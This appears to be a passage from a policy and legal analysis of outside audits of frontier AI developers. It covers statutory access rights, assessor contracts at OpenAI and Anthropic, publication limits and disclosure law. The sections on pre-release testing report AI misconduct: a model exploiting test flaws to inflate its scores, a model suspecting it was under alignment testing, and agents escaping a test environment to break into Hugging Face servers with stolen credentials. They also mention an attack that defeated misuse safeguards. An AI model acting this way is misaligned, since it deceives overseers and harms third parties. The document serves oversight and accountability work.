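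Under the New York bill, officials could inspect an unredacted copy of the report on request. The bill would exempt the report from the state's freedom of information law, and this exemption weakens the argument that officials cannot receive trade secrets safely. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. Refusing access would itself be a violation, because the penalties would apply to any failure to comply with the audit section. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

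The bill has made little progress. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 15 May 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Internet and Technology Committee the same day. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's page *S 10373* (2026) showed no later action or votes as of late July. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

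### Proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create two kinds of outside review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of compliance with its framework. The bill's rules on the auditor's competence and financial ties closely follow those of Illinois.

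A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an assessment of whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To judge that, an assessor would need evidence of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

Only organisations licensed by the Commerce Department could make these assessments. The department would set minimum requirements for them, which could include a minimum level of access. Assessors would also have a reason to insist on access, because an organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The exception would be if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor that accepted a refusal of access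 and missed the weakness would find it hard to use that defence.

DLA Piper describes a similar licensing system in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. Shumaker dates the draft to June 2026 and regards the FRONTIER Act as the narrower bill that followed it. A discussion draft gives auditors no rights, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

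A federal law could affect audits in Illinois even without overriding the state's Act, because Illinois will let developers comply with a designated federal standard instead. That standard must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. Its audits must also cover the reporting of serious incidents, which the Illinois audit of section 10 does not. Wilson Sonsini suggests that the audit requirement may make the Illinois Act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws, though the firm considers a challenge far from certain.

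### European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors broader rights than Illinois does, but it covers AI developers only if they run an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as Google and Meta do. Article 37 requires these companies to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer oral and written questions. They must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The article has applied to the first such services since August 2023.

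The European Commission's audit regulation, in force since February 2024, requires the audited company to describe its internal controls, decision-making structures and relevant algorithms before the auditor starts testing. The company must then give the auditor access to its computer systems, including test environments, and make staff available. The auditor also has access to relevant subcontractors, whereas an auditor in Illinois would have to reach them through the developer's own contracts.

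The two laws also treat secrecy differently. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires auditors to protect confidential information, but says this must not adversely affect the audit. If the Illinois law had a similar provision, a developer could hardly defend a complete ban on note-taking. Under the Act, the Commission and the national regulator receive the complete report, and the company may remove confidential information only from the published version. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Despite their rights under the Act, several auditors declined to give opinions while the Commission was investigating.

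Annex VII of the EU's AI Act sets out what a company must show a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. It applies mainly to biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose makers have not fully applied the EU's technical standards or have chosen outside certification. Its rules on access to data and models also cover certifiers of some regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems may certify their own systems.

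Annex VII grants access in stages. The notified body starts with the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It can access the model, including its parameters, only if all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient and it gives reasons for its request. This access is subject to trade secret and intellectual property law. The body may also visit the places where the company designs and tests the system.

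A notified body can withhold the certificate that a company needs to sell its system, so delay hurts the company. An auditor in Illinois has no such remedy, and a developer there can keep releasing models while it argues with its auditor. The AI Act's rules for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU institutions have moved to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for biometric and other stand-alone systems.

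Separate provisions have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of such models can use the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

The code is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The evaluators should get "adequate" access, which can include a model's internal workings and versions with fewer safeguards, subject to security measures. This access is for testing the model and does not cover meeting minutes or approval records.

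Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents and evaluating models, including through access to source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the evaluations, and they benefit from its power to compel access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

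### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

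The accord initially had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for four of its goals. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The other two goals, standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards, are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

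None of the four goals specifies how much access auditors should get. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a respected firm under a contract that lets the firm see only published documents and a few test results. The control standards due in January could specify what auditors should see, but companies should already have hired their auditors by then. An auditor negotiating in December would benefit from a term that gives it any wider access the standards later recommend.

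Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that it sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord is therefore unlikely to count as a federal substitute under the Illinois Act, which accepts only a law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits. It could still affect later audits, because the companies will sign these contracts a year before the Illinois requirement begins. If the first contracts allow interviews and tests of internal models, a developer will find it harder to argue in 2028 that such access is unreasonable.

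### The rules compared

| Rule | Who is audited | Access | Permitted restrictions | Who receives the report | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (audits from January 2028) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and group revenue above $500 million | "All materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | Limits on notes, copying, keeping and removing materials; on-site review; confidentiality | Officials and the public, both with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; no separate penalty for refusing access |
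| New York S. 10373 (bill) | Large developers under the RAISE Act | Documents submitted to the state; unredacted published documents; other "reasonably necessary" materials; a level set by a state office | Rules from the state office to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity | Officials may inspect the unredacted report; the public gets a summary | Same maximum amounts as Illinois, and they cover refusing access |
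| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions | Confidentiality that does not adversely affect the audit | The Commission and national regulator get the full report; the public gets a version without confidential information | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Makers of certain high-risk systems, mainly biometric | Documentation and data; the model only as a last resort | Security safeguards; trade-secret and intellectual property law | The company | No certificate, so no sale; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
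| General-purpose AI code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | "Adequate" access to the model for outside evaluators | Security measures | The EU's AI Office, as part of the developer's report on the model | None for breaking the code itself; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act |
| White House accord | Six named companies | No level among the four dated goals; depends on each engagement contract | Depends on each engagement contract | Depends on each engagement contract | None |

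## What access have AI developers given outside assessors, and on what terms?

The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028 and the White House accord sets no level of access, so what assessors see still depends mostly on what each developer agrees to show them. At the end of 2025, assessors could usually see little more than the public could. Brundage and colleagues observed that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used non-public information.

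In 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview Anthropic staff, and OpenAI agreed to let assessors from several organisations work inside the company. Both developers kept rights over what the resulting reports could reveal.

### Tests of models before release

The most established kind of privileged access is access to a model before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, OpenAI listed the outside testers of its o3 model as the US and UK government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for release.

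OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes somewhat broader access for GPT-5. Assessors of biological and cyber risks could test the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also shared results that it selected from its own tests.

Access to the chain of thought can change what an assessor reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe a high score might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, so it did not appear to underperform on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.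 An assessor who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to interpret the result cautiously.

METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and found one method of attack that defeated them for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reported this publicly. A developer that supplies the requests influences which weaknesses a test can reveal. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it was also working with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

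Tests of a nearly finished model come too late to catch some risks. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model that staff use, which an assessor cannot learn by questioning the model.

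### Reviews of a developer's own work

An assessor can also review tests that the developer has already run. OpenAI arranged such a review before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity by retraining it. It then asked outsiders whether its methods and results were sound.

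Over several weeks, OpenAI showed the reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining. The reviewers recommended improvements, and OpenAI changed its final retraining process as a result. It published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others, so readers can judge whether it dismissed anything important.

The reviewers did not repeat the retraining. OpenAI says few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. That is a good reason not to ask reviewers to do the work on their own machines, but a weaker reason not to let them direct one or two runs on OpenAI's. Those runs would have shown whether the published results depended on choices OpenAI had made.

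Anthropic has asked METR to review its written arguments that its models are safe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had given METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

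METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version and other materials. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main objection concerned Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. It thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

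METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Its conclusion therefore rested partly on public evidence that became available only after the release.

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic could have corrected a weakness in the report before readers learned of it. In May, METR (2026) also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of models automating AI research.

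### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next project at Anthropic was broader. Between August and October 2026, a small team examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed staff surveys and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use the company's models for free.

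METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimates depended heavily on the method. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the tests, and was 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

The team saw far more of the company than someone testing a single model would, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The team was answering a question about research speed, not auditing whether Anthropic as a whole followed its safety rules.

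According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

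These redactions matter because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

METR used the same access to review part of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement despite Anthropic's right to redact.

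### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge by Anthropic. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, meaning outsiders who work inside the company.

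Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, the non-profit's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They may also see selected alignment tests, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents supporting OpenAI's safety cases.

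Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also had to approve each assessor and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI would notice. In the first stage, they will have access to selected models, checkpoints and training data, as well as OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged.

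*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the other two assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It may set its own priorities within that run, but the agreed scope does not include other runs. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

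In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

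Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer therefore cannot report a manager's decision in confidence through Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

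The programme may also be OpenAI's way of meeting the White House accord's December deadline for hiring an external auditor. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord. If so, the identities of one signatory's auditors are public, as are many of the terms they work under.

These pilots probably do not amount to the monitoring of model safety that the accord calls for, because each covers a narrow subject for a limited time. METR's project at Anthropic is not an appointment under the accord, since it began in August, before the accord existed. None of the accord's four dated goals requires a company to publish its auditor's terms.

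### What OpenAI's earlier contracts allowed assessors to publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts deal much more with what assessors may reveal than with what they may see.

One excerpt lets an assessor use its work in research and academic publications if the use is not commercial and does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. OpenAI must also review and approve the publication in writing, even if it contains no confidential information.

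OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The excerpt does not limit the review to those purposes or set a deadline for it. If OpenAI rejected a paper because it was embarrassing, the assessor could cite the company's public explanation but would find little support in the clause itself. A better clause would require OpenAI to approve any draft unless it identified a specific secret or factual error within a fixed number of days.

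The definition of confidential information is also broad. It covers the output of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the date the assessor wants to publish, along with anything the assessor created or discovered by using that version. This has two consequences:

- An assessor who finds a serious danger before a release cannot warn the public until the model is out, unless OpenAI agrees.
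- If the assessor found the danger in a version without safeguards, the results can remain confidential even after the release, because OpenAI never releases that version.

A second excerpt treats the assessor's entire work product and the terms of the contract as confidential. If a contract contained both clauses, the assessor would need permission even to explain what access it had been given. If its report identified no problems, readers might be unable to tell whether there were none or the assessor had seen very little.

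The terms in the third excerpt are more generous and seem to come from a different kind of agreement. Researchers can publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model without prior approval. Other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. Customers will probably be using newer models by then, so this helps them less than it helps historians.

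OpenAI lists several reports that assessors published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, so the approval clause has not blocked all publication. But the published reports do not show what assessors removed to get approval, or which reports never appeared.

### Secrets and findings

Publication review is a developer's contractual right to read an assessor's report before release and ask for changes or removals. If the right covers only secrets, the developer can remove the details of a monitoring system but not the conclusion that the system failed. If the whole report needs the developer's approval, the developer can also keep that conclusion from being published.

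The contracts from 2026 are closer to the first kind. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". The word "simply" leaves some room for argument, since an unfavourable finding can also contain confidential information.

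Anthropic's right is broader on paper, because METR describes it as covering any non-public information, which arguably includes conclusions drawn from internal data. Anthropic did not interfere with METR's main conclusions, but a future assessor would be safer with a clause that excluded conclusions from the developer's right.

| Engagement | What the assessor can examine | What the developer controls | What the assessor can tell readers about the limits |
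|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Not specified | Written approval before publication | One excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews, without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
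| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models; selected tests; transcripts; safety case documents | Requests to redact non-public information; no publication of results on internal-only models | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Requests to redact confidential information; formal confirmation of what staff said | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

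Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the developer switched off monitoring of an internal-only model for two days. Under the strictest terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, the assessor would need OpenAI's written approval to publish this. Under METR's terms with Anthropic, Anthropic could redact the incident as non-public information, but METR could reveal that one of its conclusions depended on redacted information.

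Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable because an employee's casual remark can be mistaken. If an engineer mentioned a two-day gap in monitoring, Apollo might find the gap in the monitoring records. If it couldn't, and OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

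Transluce's agreement bans publishing results about internal-only models, so Transluce would probably have to leave the incident out even if it had conclusive proof. The ban means the public will learn least about the models that only assessors can examine. It is also hard to reconcile with the programme's purpose, since OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

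The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee can act on findings withheld from the public. But it is part of the organisation being assessed, so Transluce cannot take a dispute to an outside expert with the power to decide it, as the auditor could under the illustrative clause.

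### The hope of being invited back

An assessor that is free to criticise a developer may still hesitate to do so, because the developer decides whether to give it access again. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The pilot should end in mid-January, so Transluce may be negotiating the next agreement while writing its report on the pilot.

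Some of OpenAI's assessors decline the payment it offers, but that does not remove the pressure to soften their findings, because they may want future access for good reasons. Suppose an assessor believes that calling a fault "a serious failure" rather than "an area for improvement" would raise its chance of losing the next project from 10% to 30%. If it expects that project to prevent real harm, it may choose the milder words out of concern for the public.

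Anthropic's relationship with METR is some evidence against this worry. In March METR criticised the analysis behind Anthropic's safety argument, and in August Anthropic gave it eleven weeks of deeper access. METR then published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. However, outsiders cannot know whether METR softened other criticism, and a developer could never invite an assessor it expected to be harsh.

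Developers could reduce the pressure by agreeing to the terms of the next assessment before the assessor delivers its first report. They could also commit to giving their board written reasons whenever they don't renew an assessor's access. Developers could still drop an assessor for an unwelcome finding, but either step would make that harder.

Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that the price would have been more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor that might one day sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever its contract allows it to publish.

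### What developers and evaluators consider good practice

Like the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims or add to the evidence for them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also starts from developers' claims, but proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, which requires different access. The gpt-oss reviewers could help OpenAI confirm its results by reading its methods and records, but to look for a counterexample, they would have needed to choose and run their own experiments.

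Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A contract can provide for computing power and time, but it is harder to write a clause that makes executives take a report seriously. A developer could still promise to answer each recommendation in writing, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

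Developers and evaluators agree on other points. OpenAI wants outside reports to explain which claim a test supports, how the assessor set it up, and what might have distorted the result. It also asks assessors who test its models' abilities to run at least one baseline test using Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, and it leaves assessors free to add other tests. Making Codex the only permitted setup would conflict with the view of Brundage and colleagues that auditors should define their own measures rather than merely validate those the company has chosen.

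The largest difference is in how long assessors stay. Charnock and colleagues, who are researchers, not developers, recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want these to cover a developer's monitoring of its internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of its models. Apollo's two planned reports in four months would come close to that frequency, but only during the pilot. Transluce has a single visit of six weeks.

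### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors who interview a developer's staff need those staff to feel able to answer. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of a "breach of trust". The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no more specific reason (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

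Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They said Korbak had made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

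The other two cases had less to do with assessors. Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior staff knew of this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove that access, had accidentally opened a sensitive message, and had told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

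The two sides disagree most about whether the rules were clear. If the rules were clear and Korbak broke them, his dismissal is little evidence of the risk to an employee who answers an assessor's questions as instructed. If OpenAI was still writing the rules, even an employee whose job was to help an assessor could not know which answers might get him fired. Neither side has published the messages to METR that would help resolve this disagreement.

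The case shows that being an assessor's official contact may not protect an employee, but it does not prove that OpenAI punishes staff for being frank with assessors. The three researchers also feared that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible whichever account is true, because the remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not exactly what was allowed.

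OpenAI's policy on raising concerns recognises employees' right to disclose information to government agencies. METR is a private organisation, so employees could not assume that this protection covered conversations with METR. An engagement contract could protect them by stating which employees may speak to the assessor and on what subjects, and by barring the developer from disciplining anyone for an honest answer within those limits.

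The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four assessors it named in November, but Korbak considered the fear about access justified. NPR reported that he wrote on X that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" which the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

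OpenAI's list of approved employees could make matters better or worse. The three had asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, and an engineer on the list knows that the company permits the conversation. But OpenAI can also infer from the list whom the assessors are likely to have spoken to, and Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an engineer who is not on the list.

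## Which legal duties limit what a developer may show an auditor?

A developer can break the law by showing its auditor certain files, so the illustrative clause given earlier lets it withhold material where "the law forbids disclosure". But few laws forbid disclosure. Most of the duties that developers might cite only attach conditions to it, and some protect only the developer, which can waive the protection.

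| Duty | Does it forbid disclosure to an auditor? | Who can remove the obstacle | What may stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Not if the secrets are the developer's own | The developer | Nothing |
| Personal data | Only if the developer has no legal basis for sharing it | The developer, by removing identities; the people concerned, by consenting | Conversations that nobody can anonymise |
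| Confidentiality agreements | Often, unless the agreement contains an exception | The customer, supplier or data licensor | Documents whose owners refuse |
| Court protective orders | Yes, for an opponent's documents | The opponent or the court | The opponent's documents |
| Legal privilege | No, but disclosure can forfeit the protection | The developer | Legal advice |
| Export controls | Yes, if the developer lacks a licence it needs | The US Commerce Department | Controlled technology, for some of the auditor's staff |
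| Classified information | Yes, unless the auditor has a clearance and a need to know | The government | Most classified projects |
| Competition law | No, but the auditor must not pass secrets to rivals | Nobody needs to | Nothing |

### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and EU Directive 2016/943 define a trade secret in much the same way, as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's training methods would usually qualify. Both laws let the owner sue people who take, use or reveal the secret without permission, but neither stops a developer from showing its own methods to an auditor.

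If a developer let an auditor read its secret methods without a promise of confidentiality, a court might decide that it had not taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and it could lose the right to sue anyone who used them. Secrecy and use restrictions in the engagement contract can prevent this. They should last as long as the information is secret, because some American courts have refused to protect secrets that their owners shared under agreements with an end date. That may be why one of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets.

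Both laws also protect people who report wrongdoing. Under the American act, an individual is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protects the auditor's staff from claims under trade secret law, but it may not protect them from claims for breach of contract, so the engagement contract still needs its whistleblowing term.

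### Personal data

An auditor may need to read users' conversations to check whether a model's safeguards catch dangerous requests, and staff messages to learn who knew about an incident. Under the GDPR, the developer needs a legal basis for sharing these conversations and messages, and may share no more than the audit requires. It could often rely on its legitimate interest in having its safety checked, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. A legal duty to undergo an audit can also be a basis, but only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a duty under the Illinois Act would not count.

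The rules are stricter for data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life. For these, the developer needs explicit consent or one of a short list of other grounds, and a legitimate interest is not enough. People confide such things to chatbots, so a large sample of conversations will almost certainly contain some. In practice, the auditor can choose the sample and the developer can remove names and sensitive passages before the auditor reads it. To test a safeguard, the auditor needs the request, the model's answer and the filter's decision, but not the user's identity. Some conversations contain so many personal details that redaction won't work.

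The contract's data protection terms can also affect the auditor's independence. If they class the auditor as a "processor", the GDPR requires it to handle personal data only on the developer's documented instructions, which is unsuitable for an auditor that is supposed to design its own tests. An auditor that decides which data it needs, and why, is normally a "controller" with its own duties to the people the data is about. The contract should recognise this and specify how long the auditor may keep the data. If the auditor works outside Europe, the parties may need an approved mechanism for sending the data there, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses.

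The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the FTC can accuse a developer that breaks its own privacy policy of deceiving users. The Stored Communications Act forbids some online services from revealing the contents of customers' communications without consent or another exception, but it is unclear how far this covers conversations with chatbots. A developer can reduce both risks by telling users in advance that outside auditors may read samples of their conversations.

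### Duties to business partners and courts

Developers' contracts with many other companies require them to keep information confidential. A bank may want to keep its use of a model secret, and a publisher that licenses its archive for training may want to hide the price. The wording of each contract determines what the developer may show an auditor. Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosure to professional advisers or auditors, though a court might read "auditors" as meaning only the people who check the developer's accounts.

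Many agreements also allow any disclosure that the law requires. That exception should help auditors in Illinois from 2028, because the Act will require developers to give them access. It does not help in a voluntary audit, because the developer has only agreed to disclose. The engagement contract can require the developer to ask its partners for consent on the first day, and to name safety auditors in the exceptions to its future agreements.

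If a partner refuses, the auditor may still be able to get what it needs by reading the publisher's licence with the price blacked out, or by asking the publisher to confirm directly which archives it supplied. But the auditor should not press the developer to break its promise, because the partner could then have a claim against the auditor too.

Court orders leave less room for negotiation. In American lawsuits, judges often issue protective orders that let each side use the other's confidential documents only for the case. If a newspaper sued a developer over copyright, such an order would bar the developer from showing its auditor the newspaper's confidential internal records, whatever the engagement contract said. The auditor would need the newspaper's consent or the court's permission, and a developer that ignored the order could be punished for contempt.

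Such orders do not usually restrict what a company does with its own documents. The same developer could therefore show the auditor its own training-data records, even if it had marked them "highly confidential" before giving them to the newspaper's lawyers. An auditor that faces this objection should ask to read the order, which is often public.

### What happens to legal advice when an auditor sees it

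American law gives a developer two main protections for its lawyers' work. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, and it protects the lawyers' opinions most strongly. The developer may show either kind of material to an auditor, but doing so risks having to show it to opponents in court.

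In *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP*, the federal appeals court in Washington explained why sharing material affects attorney-client privilege and work-product protection differently (Sentelle, 2010). Voluntary disclosure waives the privilege because it is inconsistent with a confidential relationship between lawyer and client. Work-product protection exists to stop opponents from exploiting a lawyer's preparation, so it is lost only if the material goes to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it on to one.

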